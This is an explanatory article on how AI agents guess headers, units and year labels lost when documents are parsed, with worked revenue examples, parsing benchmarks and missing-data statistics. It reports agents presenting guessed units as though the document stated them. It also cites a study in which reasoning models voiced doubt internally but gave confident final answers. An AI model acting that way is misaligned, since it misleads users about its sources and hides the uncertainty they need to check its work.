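# How AI agents silently fill in headers, units and labels lost in document parsing

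## What is silent imputation in a document pipeline?

Silent imputation occurs when an AI agent fills in information lost in document parsing with its own predictions, then reports the result as though the document contained that information. Document parsing converts a PDF, a scan or a photograph of a page into text, tables and fields that software can process. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools and acting on its own intermediate results, and it often receives a document only after it has been parsed. For example, a parsed table may keep all its numbers but lose the line that gave their unit or the row of years above them, and the agent may then supply the unit or the years itself.

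### From the page to the answer

*MDPBench* (2026), a benchmark for parsing documents in many languages, describes the traditional pipeline. First, a layout detection model draws boxes around the blocks on the page and labels each one as a paragraph, a table, a formula and so on. Specialised models then read the contents of the boxes. One turns the pixels of a text block into characters, while another identifies the rows, columns and merged cells of a table. Finally, the software merges the pieces and puts them into reading order.

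The result is usually in Markdown, HTML or JSON. Markdown is plain text with light markup, HTML is the markup of web pages and has tags for captions and header cells, and JSON stores values under named fields. The choice of format can matter when a header is missing, because the common Markdown table syntax requires a header row. A converter with no header to use must leave the heading cells blank or move the first row of data into them.

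Long documents then go through retrieval, in which software splits the parsed text into passages, finds the ones that best match a question and places them in the model's input. *PaddleOCR-VL* (2025) names this method, retrieval-augmented generation, as one of the main uses of parsed documents. A split in the wrong place can separate a table from its caption even when the parser kept both. The agent then reads the passages, does its arithmetic, and writes an answer or passes a figure to the next step of its task.

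Many newer parsers replace most of the early stages with one vision-language model, which turns an image into text. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such systems as mapping the page image directly to its structured form, handling text recognition, layout, tables and reading order together. The older design let developers tune each part separately, but *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) notes that it needed several independent models and became cumbersome. Hybrids are also common, with a layout stage that picks out the regions and a vision-language model that transcribes each one.

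The designs tend to lose a header in different ways. In a staged or hybrid system, if the layout detector misses a caption, the caption's pixels never reach the later stages. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of optical character recognition by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), notes that the final assembly cannot recover what was missed, so the output has a gap. A vision-language model instead generates each word from the image and the words it has already written. When low resolution or an unfamiliar layout weakens the visual evidence, Li and colleagues warn, the model may rely on learned priors (expectations formed from its training data) and produce content that the page does not support.

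When parsing loses a header, the agent may receive a gap or a plausible header that was never on the page. The invented header is harder for the agent to detect because nothing in its input shows the error.

### What gives a cell its meaning

The survey *Web Table Extraction, Retrieval and Augmentation* (2020) defines a table as a grid in which a row number and a column number identify each cell. A reader also needs the structural context (the headers, units, labels, captions and footnotes around the values) to know what a value measures, when, and in what unit.

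Statistical offices have long had rules for this. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, in UNECE's *Making Data Meaningful Part 2* (2009), lists five supports that a table needs:

- a title that answers what, where and when;
- column headers, with the unit, period or area where relevant;
- row stubs, the labels in the first column;
- footnotes for definitions and other necessary detail;
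- a source line.

A table passes the guide's test if someone could copy it into another document and still make sense of it, and parsing is that kind of copying.

Reading a cell correctly can even depend on a footnote. One of UNECE's model tables shows Canadian manufacturing sales in millions of dollars. Yukon's sales go from 3 in June 2008 to 4 in July, an apparent rise of a third, but the table gives the change as 45.5 percent. According to a footnote, Statistics Canada calculated the percentages from figures in thousands of dollars, before rounding to millions. Without the footnote, the percentage looks like a mistake, and an agent might well "correct" it.

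Software relies mostly on column headers to interpret a table. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026) observe in *ParseBench*, a parsing benchmark for agents, that most systems treat a table as a collection of records, where each row is a set of values keyed by the column headers. Without the headers, the values have no keys, and Zhang and colleagues call such a table "essentially useless" to downstream systems. That is slightly too strong, since some questions can still be answered after some context is lost, as a small example shows.

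### An invented example

Suppose that a company's annual report has a table of revenue by region. The company and its figures are invented. The caption is "in thousands of euros", and the table looks like this:

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| North | 4,210 | 3,980 |
| South | 1,875 | 2,040 |
| Total | 6,085 | 6,020 |

The parser drops the caption and the header row. It keeps the row labels, all six numbers and a sentence above the table that identifies the figures as revenue by region. A user asks the agent how much total revenue grew.

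The true answer is 6,085 minus 6,020, or 65 thousand euros: 65,000 euros, a rise of 1.08 percent. To get there from the parsed text the agent has to guess the unit and the order of the years. Even if it gets the currency right, the guesses lead to quite different answers:

| Assumed unit | Assumed order of years | Change in revenue | Change in percent |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Thousands of euros | 2025, 2024 | +65,000 euros | +1.08 |
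| Euros | 2025, 2024 | +65 euros | +1.08 |
| Millions of euros | 2025, 2024 | +65 million euros | +1.08 |
| Thousands of euros | 2024, 2025 | −65,000 euros | −1.07 |
| Euros | 2024, 2025 | −65 euros | −1.07 |
| Millions of euros | 2024, 2025 | −65 million euros | −1.07 |

The percentage depends on the order of the years but not on the unit, provided that both columns use the same unit. If each printed number stands for *k* euros, growth is (6,085*k* − 6,020*k*) / 6,020*k*, and *k* cancels. Reversing the years turns a growth rate *r* into −*r*/(1 + *r*), which for small changes is almost the same number with the opposite sign. Here, a rise of 1.08 percent becomes a fall of 1.07 percent, which looks equally plausible.

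General knowledge narrows the choice of unit but doesn't settle it. A company with regional divisions is unlikely to have total revenue of 6,085 euros, so single euros are a poor guess. Thousands and millions are both plausible for a company the agent doesn't know, because accounting rules allow either. The International Accounting Standards Board's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* accepts amounts in thousands or millions as long as the company discloses the level of rounding. According to IAS Plus, in *IFRS 18*, the standard applies to annual periods beginning on or after 1 January 2027. That is too late for this report, but IAS 1, which IFRS 18 replaces, has the same provision.

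The agent also cannot assume the order of the years. The IASB requires figures for the current and preceding periods but does not prescribe which comes first, and UNECE recommends chronological order for time series but allows the reverse for longer ones. The user asked how much revenue *grew*, which favours the column order that shows growth. That order is correct here, but the same wording would have favoured the wrong order if revenue had fallen.

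### Imputation, and what makes it silent

Imputation means substituting an estimated value for a missing one. The term comes from statistics, and NIST's *imputation*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, applies it to unusable responses as well as missing ones. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) tests language models on gaps in tables and defines imputation as replacement "according to a predefined strategy". An agent that guesses a unit in the middle of a task usually has no such strategy and hasn't considered why the value is missing. Statisticians address that question by classifying data as missing completely at random (MCAR), at random (MAR) or not at random (MNAR).

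Imputation is a legitimate practice that statistical agencies use routinely, with labels on the imputed values as a safeguard. The US National Center for Education Statistics' *Statistical Standards* require that every imputed value on a data file be clearly identified. The guidelines in Statistics Canada's *Imputation* ask producers to record which values they imputed and by which method, and to keep the originals. They also warn that analyses can be misleading if analysts treat imputed values as observed ones.

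Silent imputation occurs when an agent estimates missing information and presents the estimate as if it came from the document. This is true even if the guess is right. For example, an agent might assume that a table is in thousands of euros and correctly answer "65,000 euros" without mentioning the assumption. The same assumption may be wrong for the next table, and the user cannot tell the two cases apart.

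An imputation also counts as silent when the model expresses doubt in its reasoning but not in its output. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer, found that two reasoning models often invented missing context and gave definite final answers even when their written reasoning expressed uncertainty. A user who reads only the final answer does not see that uncertainty.

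A system can also leave the gap unfilled, which in JSON usually means returning null to show that a field is empty or absent. Returning null avoids inventing a unit, but it doesn't show whether the page had no unit or the parser lost it. UNECE noticed a similar problem in paper tables, where "NA" can stand for "not available" or "not applicable", so a table that uses it has to define it.

### Four ways to respond to the gap

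An agent that needs a missing unit or header can do one of four things.

**Infer silently.** The agent answers that revenue grew by 65,000 euros, or 1.08 percent, and leaves it there.

The agent can **infer and say so**. It gives the same figures but adds that the extracted table had no headings, and that it assumed the amounts were in thousands of euros with the latest year first. This doesn't make the guess more accurate, but it lets the user check both assumptions, probably in a few seconds with the report open.

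The agent can go back to the original file, find the table and read its caption and headings. This step comes first in statistical practice. Statistics Canada describes imputation as happening after staff have followed up with respondents where possible. The agent needs access to the file and a way to find the right spot. Li and colleagues note that plain Markdown or HTML output generally omits links between text and its region of the image. Zhang and colleagues include providing such links among the five abilities they test, because people in regulated work must be able to trace a value to its source.

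**Abstaining** means declining to give a definite answer because the available information does not settle it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. Asking the user for the unit counts as abstaining, since the agent withholds its answer until the user replies. An agent can also abstain on only part of an answer. If it recovers the years but not the unit, it can report growth of 1.08 percent and decline only to give the amount in euros.

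Published tests do not always make these distinctions. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it refrains from answering directly, which includes caveats and partial answers as well as a plain "I don't know". An answer that states its assumptions may therefore be counted with refusals. Definite answers, given without a caveat to questions whose context lacks a needed detail, are more informative about silent imputation. Their example is similar to the revenue table. A dog's owner gives a prescription of 5 milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to administer, but never mentions the dog's weight.

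### Misreadings and justified inferences

A plain misreading can look like silent imputation. Zhang and colleagues give the case of a parser that transcribes an interest rate of 2.0 percent as 0.2 percent. That parser misread evidence that was present, whereas silent imputation fills in something the text lacks. The difference affects which checks work. If the parser read North's 4,210 as 4,270, the error would show because the regions would no longer add up to the total. Adding up the regions would not reveal a wrong unit, which multiplies every number by the same factor, or a wrong order of years, which only swaps the column labels. The distinction is less clear in a vision-language model, which may partly read and partly guess a smudged heading.

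The other is an inference that the remaining text justifies. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) limits table repairs to values for which visible evidence determines one exact replacement. Under that rule, an agent could restore the lost 2,040 in the example because it must equal 6,020 minus 3,980. Statistics Canada recognises this kind of deduction as logical imputation, which still calls for a record.

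Lost headers can pass the same test. Suppose the report's opening letter gives 2025 revenue as 6.1 million euros. Then the numbers must be in thousands, and the first column must be 2025, because 6,020 thousand would round to 6.0 million.

Other tables in the same document can help the agent infer the order of the years. Staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, have no preference about chronological order but expect it to be the same throughout a filing. If the example came from an SEC filing in which every other table put the latest year first, the agent would have good grounds for reading this one the same way. It still could not be certain, because companies do not always follow staff guidance, and the order of the years would not help it identify the unit.

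## How do parsers lose headers and units, and do quality scores show it?

Parsing can damage the structural context of a table in dozens of ways, and many of them leave a table that still looks right. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, list 57 types of table error, from swapped column headers to an extra blank row. They compiled the list to test scoring methods, by deliberately damaging correct tables and measuring how far each score fell. The list therefore doesn't show how often real parsers make each error.

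### How headers and units disappear

The simplest loss is a missing header row. In a staged pipeline, this can happen when the layout detector's box around a table starts below the headers. It can also happen when a parser splits a long table at a page or section boundary, because only the first part keeps the header.

A parser can also keep the headers but put them over the wrong columns. If the header row slides one column to the right, every column gets its left neighbour's header. In a table with the headers Region, 2025, 2024 and 2023, the figures for 2024 would appear under 2025.

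Multi-level headers are harder to carry over because a header in the top row often spans several columns. Horn and Keuper (2026) point out in *Beyond String Matching* that HTML can record the width of such a cell, but Markdown cannot. Parsers that write Markdown therefore use workarounds, such as repeating a header over each column or joining two levels into one. Horn and Keuper treat this flattening as harmless, while Doulcet and colleagues rate joined header rows as a major error. For an agent that only needs to know what a number means, Horn and Keuper's view seems more reasonable as long as the joined header keeps all the words, since "Three months ended Sep 30, 2024" is clear on one line or two.

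Losing the width of a header is more harmful. Suppose that a company reports its revenue for three months and for nine months, each for 2025 and 2024. The parser keeps the two upper headers but not their widths, so both move to the left:

| | Three months | Nine months | | |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| | 2025 | 2024 | 2025 | 2024 |
| Revenue | 410 | 395 | 1,220 | 1,160 |

The 395 is revenue for three months of 2024, but it now appears under "Nine months". The real nine-month figures, 1,220 and 1,160, have no period label.

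Parsers can lose units in several places. A table's title row may end in "USD thousands", and a parser that drops the row also drops the unit. A parser can also drop the symbols next to numbers, turning 62% into 62 and £86.50 into 86.50, so that a reader can no longer tell a share from a count, or an amount of money from a plain number. Other tables put units in their own column, which may come out blank.

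Even a correct parse can make a unit easier to lose later. Doulcet and colleagues count it as harmless when a parser moves the title row out of the table and prints it as a heading just above. That is a fair way to judge the parser, but software that later splits the text into passages can more easily separate the heading, and any unit in it, from the table.

A parser may also read a raised footnote digit as part of the number before it, so that 98 with a reference to note 1 becomes 981. The agent then loses the pointer to the footnote as well as the correct number. The same error after a word, as in "billion1", is easier to spot, and Doulcet and colleagues rate it as minor.

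Finally, a parser may merge two tables. The second table's header then becomes an ordinary row, and software that takes its column names from the top row will put the second table's values under the first table's headers. If the first table gives revenue by region and the second gives staff numbers, 310 employees in the North could become revenue of 310.

### A visible gap or a plausible table

These losses differ in how easily an agent could notice them. The severity ratings below come from Doulcet and colleagues.

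| Loss | What the agent receives | Is the loss visible? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header rows missing | Numbers without column headers | Yes | Critical |
| Units column left blank | An empty column | Yes | Major |
| Group labels missing | Blank cells beside several rows | Yes | Major |
| Widths of merged headers lost | Some headers over the wrong columns, some columns without one | Partly | Major |
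| Two tables merged | A header row among the data | Partly | Major |
| Title row missing, with its unit | A tidy table without a unit | No | Major |
| Percent or currency signs missing | Plain numbers | No | Major |
| Header row shifted by one column | Real headers over the wrong values | Rarely | Critical |
| Wrong year in a header | A believable year | No | Critical |
| Footnote mark read as a digit | A believable number | Rarely | Critical |

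An agent that sees a gap in a parsed table has a reason to stop, though it may still fill the gap silently. A shifted header or a wrong year leaves no visible gap, so the agent can read the parsed table perfectly and still give a wrong answer. A check on the agent's reasoning would not find the error.

A lost unit is the most likely of these to be filled in silently. The table looks complete, but the agent needs a unit to state an amount and may supply one without detecting that the table has none.

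Gaps do not always stay visible, either. In the revenue example from the previous section, a Markdown converter that fills the empty header with the first row of data would turn 4,210 and 3,980 into column headers.

Doulcet and colleagues define a critical error as one that can mislead a reader, and a major error as one that leaves a visible gap. Their rating of the lost title row does not fit these definitions well, because the loss leaves no visible gap and a wrong guess between thousands and millions changes every amount by a factor of 1,000. They rate a similar loss in charts as critical, when a parser writes percentages as fractions or changes the scale of the values without marking the change. A lost unit in a table probably deserves the same rating if an agent calculates with the numbers.

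### Why similarity scores miss these losses

The usual way to test a table parser is to compare its output with a correct copy of the table and measure how similar the two are. The standard measure is TEDS, short for tree edit distance-based similarity. It represents each table as a tree, in which the table branches into rows and the rows into cells. It then finds the cheapest set of edits that turns one tree into the other. Adding or removing a row or cell costs 1, and changing the text in a cell costs the share of characters that differ. If *d* is the total cost and the larger tree has *N* nodes, then

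TEDS = 1 − *d*/*N*

A table with five columns, one header row and 50 data rows has a tree of 307 nodes (one for the table, 51 for the rows and 255 for the cells), not counting optional tags that group the rows. A parser that drops the header row loses one row node and five cell nodes, so it scores 1 − 6/307, or 0.98. A parser that keeps the header but reads 2025 as 2024 in one cell gets one character in four wrong, so it scores 1 − 0.25/307, or more than 0.999.

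GriTS (grid table similarity) compares tables as grids instead of trees. It aligns the rows and columns of the two grids and scores structure and content separately. In the same example, the header is lost but the other 250 cells all match. Precision, the share of the output that is right, is 1, and recall, the share of the original that survives, is 250/255. Together they give a content score of 0.99.

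Both metrics give a header cell about as much weight as any other cell, although every value in the column depends on it. Zhang and colleagues object that both penalise a parser heavily for reordering columns, even if each value stays with its header, but only mildly for dropping all the headers.

Horn and Keuper tested the scores against human judgement. Three people each rated 518 pairs of original and parsed tables from 0 to 10, according to whether the values, the headers and the links between them had survived. TEDS correlated with the average rating at 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the best version of GriTS reached 0.70. When Horn and Keuper had language models rate the tables, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31b-it reached 0.93.

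The instructions to the models help explain the difference. They require a low score if a reader with only the parsed table could not match every cell to its header. This is close to UNECE's test of whether a table still makes sense in another document.

Horn and Keuper used Gemma to score 21 parsers on 451 tables. MinerU2.5, GLM-4.5V and Qwen3-VL-235B all scored 0.78 on TEDS, but Gemma gave them 6.49, 7.98 and 8.43 out of 10. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 9.55. Horn and Keuper still found some cells attached to the wrong headers when they inspected the Gemini 3 models' output by hand.

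An average score can also hide whether a parser omits tables or returns damaged ones that look plausible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini averaged 7.02 and 7.14, but Claude often missed a table entirely and copied the others almost perfectly, while many of GPT-5 mini's tables scored between 5 and 8, which suggests frequent partial damage. Horn and Keuper note that a missed table may be preferable to a corrupted one in some applications. One example is an agent that can return to the page, since a missing table at least gives it a reason to look.

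Horn and Keuper took their tables from scientific papers and placed them on synthetic pages, so their test does not cover financial reports or scans. Because they also removed the captions beforehand, the test cannot detect a unit lost with its caption. The best language models agreed with one another more closely than the human raters did. Horn and Keuper take this as a sign of a shared prior, so the models may also share some mistakes.

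### Scoring a table as a set of records

Zhang and colleagues designed a score called TableRecordMatch to give headers more weight. It treats each row as a record, in which the column headers are the keys. The method pairs each true record *g* with a parsed record *p* and counts the keys that appear in both with the same value. It divides this count by the number of different keys in the two records together:

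RecordSim(*g*, *p*) = (shared keys with equal values) / (all keys in *g* or *p*)

The table's score is the sum over all pairs, divided by the number of records in the true or the parsed table, whichever is larger. Missing and invented rows therefore also lower the score.

Suppose the true headers are Region, 2025, 2024 and 2023, and the parser reads 2023 as 2022. In each record, three keys match and have the right values. The original and parsed records have five different keys between them, because 2023 appears only in the original and 2022 only in the output. Each record therefore scores 3/5, or 0.6, and so does the whole table, regardless of how many rows it has.

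Other header errors also lower the score substantially. If the parser swaps two of the four headers, all four keys match but two have the wrong values (unless those values are equal), and the score is 0.5. If it drops all the headers, no keys match and the score is 0, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 in the examples for TEDS and GriTS. A single wrong header lowers the score less in a wide table. With *n* columns the score is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is 0.82 for ten columns.

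However, TableRecordMatch can fail to detect missing units. If the parser drops "in thousands of euros" from above the table, every key and value still matches, and the score stays at 1.

In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues average TableRecordMatch with GriTS and call the result GTRM. Averaging softens the penalty again, so the 50-row table without headers would score about 0.5. TableRecordMatch cannot represent some complex tables, such as those with several separate header rows or with headers both along the top and down the side. Zhang and colleagues score these with GriTS alone, so some of the tables with the most difficult headers get the more lenient score.

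### Scoring errors by their severity

In *ParseBench-2*, which appeared in November 2026, seven months after the first version, Doulcet and colleagues decide how much each error should lower the score and then adjust the scoring method to match. On a scale of 100, a critical error must lower the score by at least 10 points, a major error by at least 5, and a minor error by between 1 and 25. A harmless change must not lower it at all.

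The benchmark has 4,317 pages, of which 1,753 test tables, including 149 pages chosen for their complex headers and 319 pages of financial tables. The scoring method checks each value together with its row labels and column headers. If a parser moves Europe's revenue of 901 from 2024 to 2023, the combination is wrong even though the digits are unchanged. A value that has lost its unit gets half credit.

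Correct content elsewhere on the page could still hide a serious error, so Doulcet and colleagues add a cap. The final score is the lower of the content score and the cap, where

cap = 100 − 10*C* − 5*M* − *m*

Here *C*, *M* and *m* are the numbers of critical, major and minor errors, and minor errors can take off no more than 15 points in total. In tables with more than 80 cells, the first error at each level counts in full and later ones count for less. In a 240-cell table, each later error counts for 80/240, or a third, so four critical errors count as two, and the cap is 80.

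A single wrong year in a header therefore limits an otherwise perfect table to a score of 90. A table that has lost only the title row containing its unit can still score up to 95. Users who consider that too generous can raise the penalty without rerunning the parsers, because the benchmark stores detected errors separately from their penalties.

Doulcet and colleagues measured how well each scoring method followed their severity rules. Full agreement is 100, and the figure can fall below zero. For tables, their new method scored 87.8. The best of the other methods, T-LAG from the PulseBench-Tab benchmark, scored 58.2, and GTRM scored −9.7.

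GTRM's score is negative mainly because it penalised harmless changes. The formula deducts one point for each percent of harmless changes that a method penalises, and GTRM penalised 80 percent of them, which accounts for 80 of the 109.7 points it lost. It lost the other 29.7 for giving errors too small or too large a penalty. The new method lost 12.2 points, all for the same reason. It therefore handles errors better than GTRM, but by much less than the headline figures suggest. Doulcet and colleagues also developed their method on these test cases, an advantage that the older methods did not have.

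They then tested 44 configurations of document parsers and vision-language models. These are the ten with the highest overall scores, in order of their scores for tables:

| System | Type | Tables | Overall |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | Document parser | 94.6 | 90.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Vision-language model | 94.1 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (low) | Vision-language model | 92.8 | 84.2 |
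| Datalab (Accurate) | Document parser | 90.3 | 81.3 |
| LlamaParse (Agentic) | Document parser | 89.9 | 86.0 |
| LlamaParse (Cost Effective) | Document parser | 87.2 | 84.6 |
| Reducto | Document parser | 84.9 | 83.9 |
| Pulse (Ultra 2) | Document parser | 84.7 | 82.7 |
| Extend (Parse 2) | Document parser | 84.2 | 83.2 |
| Extend (Parse Light) | Document parser | 81.4 | 81.6 |

The table scores are averages over pages and cover every kind of error, so they don't measure how often a system gets a header wrong. LlamaParse's 94.6 could come from one critical error on each of about half the pages, or from losing about one table in twenty completely and making no other mistakes. These would be very different risks for an agent.

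LlamaIndex employees created both benchmarks, and the company sells LlamaParse, the top-ranked parser. They published the first benchmark's data and scoring code and report competitors' scores in detail, but they chose the pages, penalties and weights. For tables, where LlamaParse and Claude Opus 5.5 are only half a point apart, slightly different choices could have reversed their order. Most of LlamaParse's overall lead over Claude comes from charts, where it scores 92.6 against Claude's 74.1.

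Doulcet and colleagues describe the severity levels as their own expert judgement and have not yet tested whether a lower score means more mistakes in later work. LlamaIndex promoted the first benchmark with the example of an agent that reads the wrong column because the headers are misaligned, then approves an insurance claim. That could well happen, but a parsing score cannot measure how often it does.

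## What does missing-data theory say about a lost header or unit?

Whether an agent can safely guess a lost unit depends partly on why the parser lost it. If the parser drops units at random, the tables that lose theirs are a fair sample of all tables, and the most common unit is a reasonable guess. If it mostly drops one kind of unit, that guess can be wrong more often than right. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026) traces research on missing data to the 1930s, but the framework statisticians use today comes from *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976).

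### Three kinds of missingness

Rubin's idea was to model the pattern of gaps as well as the data. Let *Y* be all the values that a complete file would contain, made up of an observed part *O* and a lost part *L*. Let *M* be a list of the same length as *Y*, with a 1 for each observed value and a 0 for each missing one. The missingness mechanism is P(*M* | *Y*), the probability of a pattern of gaps given the complete data. There are three cases:

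- Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if P(*M* | *Y*) = P(*M*), so that the values have no bearing on which of them go missing.
- Data are missing at random (MAR) if P(*M* | *Y*) = P(*M* | *O*). The chance of a gap may depend on the observed values, but once these are known it doesn't depend on the lost ones.
- Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of a gap depends on the lost values even after taking the observed ones into account.

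Fan gives the example of a survey in which men withhold their weight more often than women. If the survey records sex and a man's weight doesn't affect whether he reports it, the data are missing at random. If heavier men are more likely to withhold their weight, the data are not missing at random.

Applying Rubin's definitions to document parsers extends his theory beyond its original purpose. Three hypothetical parsers illustrate how the definitions might apply. The first sometimes times out and returns a table without its caption. The timeouts are unrelated to the page, so the captions are missing completely at random.

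The second parser loses captions more often above wide tables, but its output preserves the number of columns. Among tables of the same width, it loses captions equally often whether the values are in thousands or millions, so these captions are missing at random.

The third parser drops captions that run to a second line. Suppose that companies reporting in millions tend to write longer captions, such as "in millions of euros, except per-share amounts". The caption's length is lost with the caption, so nothing in the output explains why the unit is missing, and the units are missing not at random. Many real header losses are probably like this, because the features that cause them, such as several levels of headings, small print and unusual wording, are part of the header itself.

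### When the cause can be ignored

Rubin showed that an analyst using Bayesian or likelihood methods can ignore the missingness mechanism under two conditions. The data must be missing at random, and the parameters of the data must be distinct from those of the mechanism, meaning that the value of one places no limit on the other. In a parsing pipeline, a parameter *θ* might be the share of tables in thousands, and *φ* might describe how often the parser fails. Under the two conditions, the probability of everything the analyst sees splits into two factors:

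P(*O*, *M* | *θ*, *φ*) = P(*M* | *O*, *φ*) × P(*O* | *θ*)

Only the second factor depends on *θ*, so the first does not affect comparisons between values of *θ*.

Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, caution that practitioners may misread this result as permission to forget that data are missing. They also found that statisticians use "missing at random" for two different conditions. Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors require the equality to hold for every pattern that could have occurred.

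Because of this difference, the statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle once disagreed about whether a dataset with no gaps was missing at random. Heitjan said it was, since nothing was missing, while Diggle said it wasn't, since the chance of observing a value depended on the value itself.

An agent reasoning about a single table needs only Rubin's condition to hold for the gap in that table, but a developer who wants to know how an estimate will perform over thousands of future files needs the stronger version.

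### A gap without a mark

In a survey file, a refused question leaves a blank cell, so the analyst knows *M*, the record of which values are missing. Document parsing often loses *M* along with the header or unit, so the parsed text doesn't show that anything is missing.

Seaman and colleagues give an example in which two people each supply two numbers, and the complete data are 10, 3, 4 and 2. If the 3 is missing, the observed data are 10, 4 and 2. Without *M*, which records which values are missing, a reader cannot tell where the gap was and may take the 4 for the first person's second number. Something similar happens when a parser drops a blank heading and the remaining headings shift over the wrong columns.

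A lost unit leaves even less trace, because a table may lack a unit either because the parser dropped it or because the source never stated one. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 tables state a unit, and the other 100 print full amounts in euros with no unit line. If the parser drops 5 percent of the units, the agent receives 145 tables without one, and 100 of them (69 percent) really are in plain euros. If the parser drops 20 percent, the agent receives 280 such tables, and only 36 percent are in plain euros. Ignoring any clue from the size of the numbers, the best guess about a table without a unit depends on the parser's loss rate, which the agent doesn't know.

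A missingness mark is an explicit sign in the output that the parser could not recover something. Adding one would restore *M*. The agent still would not know the missing unit, but it could rule out the 100 tables that never had a unit.

### When the usual guess is mostly wrong

Even an agent that knows a unit is missing can be misled by what is normal. Suppose that 70 percent of tables are in thousands and 30 percent in millions. The parser drops the unit from 5 percent of the tables in thousands and 20 percent of those in millions. For 1,000 tables, the invented figures work out as follows:

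| True unit | Tables | Unit lost | Unit kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Thousands | 700 | 35 | 665 |
| Millions | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 905 |

Of the 95 tables without a unit, 60 (63 percent) are in millions. An agent that always guesses thousands is therefore wrong for most of these tables, even though most tables in the collection are in thousands.

The calculation is an instance of Bayes' theorem. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Marformer*, a paper about a neural network that predicts missing values, write the general version as a product of two factors. For a lost unit it becomes:

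P(unit | rest of table, unit lost) ∝ P(unit | rest of table) × P(unit lost | unit, rest of table)

The probability that a lost unit was a particular candidate is proportional to how likely that candidate is given the rest of the document, multiplied by how likely the parser was to lose it. A language model's prior can supply the first factor. When units are missing at random, the second factor is the same for every candidate and cancels. When they are not, the agent needs the second factor too, and Singh and colleagues point out that nobody can learn it from the incomplete data alone.

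The odds start at 7 to 3 in favour of thousands. Because the parser loses "millions" four times as often as "thousands", the odds become 7 to 12. A milder bias, with "millions" lost less than 7/3 (about 2.33) times as often, would make thousands a less reliable guess but still the better one.

This kind of bias can also make a test misleading. A developer might take the 905 tables that kept their units, delete the units at random and check the agent's guesses. Always guessing thousands would score 73 percent (665 out of 905) on this test, but only 37 percent on the tables that really lost their units.

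A model trained on the parser's output would learn from the same distorted sample. Singh and colleagues describe a related problem they call observability bias. They show that hiding observed values and training a network to predict them can teach it the wrong probabilities, even if the original data are missing at random.

Parsing has one advantage over surveys because the missing value usually still exists. A survey organisation may never learn the income of someone who refuses to give it, but a developer can open a sample of the original pages, record which units the parser dropped, and estimate the second factor directly.

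### One guess or several

Single imputation fills each gap with one value. Multiple imputation, which Rubin developed in later work, fills it several times with random draws from a probability distribution. The analyst runs the same calculation on each completed dataset and combines the results, and disagreement among them shows how much the missing value affects the answer.

*Why and when multiple imputation works*, a section of Stef van Buuren's online textbook, sets out the formulas, known as Rubin's rules. Suppose that there are *m* completed datasets. The *i*th gives an estimate *Q*ᵢ, with a variance *U*ᵢ that measures ordinary sampling error. The combined estimate *Q̄* and the average variance *Ū* are

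*Q̄* = (1/*m*) Σ *Q*ᵢ and *Ū* = (1/*m*) Σ *U*ᵢ

The variance between the estimates is

*B* = Σ (*Q*ᵢ − *Q̄*)² / (*m* − 1)

and the total variance is

*T* = *Ū* + (1 + 1/*m*) *B*

The extra *B*/*m* term accounts for the limited number of draws. The share of the total variance due to the missing data is λ = (1 + 1/*m*) *B*/*T*.

Van Buuren uses ten imputations to fit a regression of body mass index on age in a small health dataset with gaps. For the effect of age, *Ū* is 0.906 and *B* is 0.238, so the total variance is 0.906 + 1.1 × 0.238, or about 1.17. λ is 0.22, which means that about 22% of the variance comes from the missing data and the rest from sampling.

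A lost unit behaves quite differently. Return to the company with printed revenue of 6,085, and suppose that the agent has recovered the years and the currency but not the scale. It assigns these probabilities:

| Unit | Probability | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Thousands of euros | 0.80 | 6.085 million euros |
| Millions of euros | 0.18 | 6.085 billion euros |
| Single euros | 0.02 | 6,085 euros |

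With many draws, the combined estimate of revenue approaches

0.80 × 6,085,000 + 0.18 × 6,085,000,000 + 0.02 × 6,085

which is about 1.1 billion euros. No candidate unit gives this figure. It is 181 times the most likely value and less than a fifth of the next most likely. Averaging the logarithms instead gives about 18 million euros, which is no better.

The estimate is still misleading when reported with its variance. The company's total is not a sample, so *Ū* is zero and λ is 1, a value van Buuren considers unlikely in practice. The standard deviation is about 2.3 billion euros, so an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the average would run from about −3.6 billion to 5.8 billion euros. It would include negative revenue but leave out 6.085 billion, which has an 18 percent chance of being right.

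Rubin's rules suit this case poorly because they summarise the draws with a centre and a spread, while the possible answers are three points far apart. The agent should report the candidates separately, with their probabilities if it has good grounds for them. Percentage growth is 1.08 percent under all three units, so there is nothing to combine.

Repeated draws also don't correct a wrong distribution. Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, argues that more draws bring the combined estimate closer to the average under the assumed distribution, which may not be close to the truth. The same applies to asking a language model for the unit fifty times. If it answers "thousands" 48 times, that is good evidence that the model gives this answer a high probability, but only weak evidence that the page used that unit.

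The probabilities in the table may also need correcting for how often the parser loses each unit. Suppose they reflect only what is usual for such companies, and the parser loses the label "millions" 20 percent of the time and each of the other two labels 5 percent of the time. Bayes' theorem then gives thousands a probability of 0.52, millions 0.47 and single euros 0.01, so thousands is no longer a safe guess.

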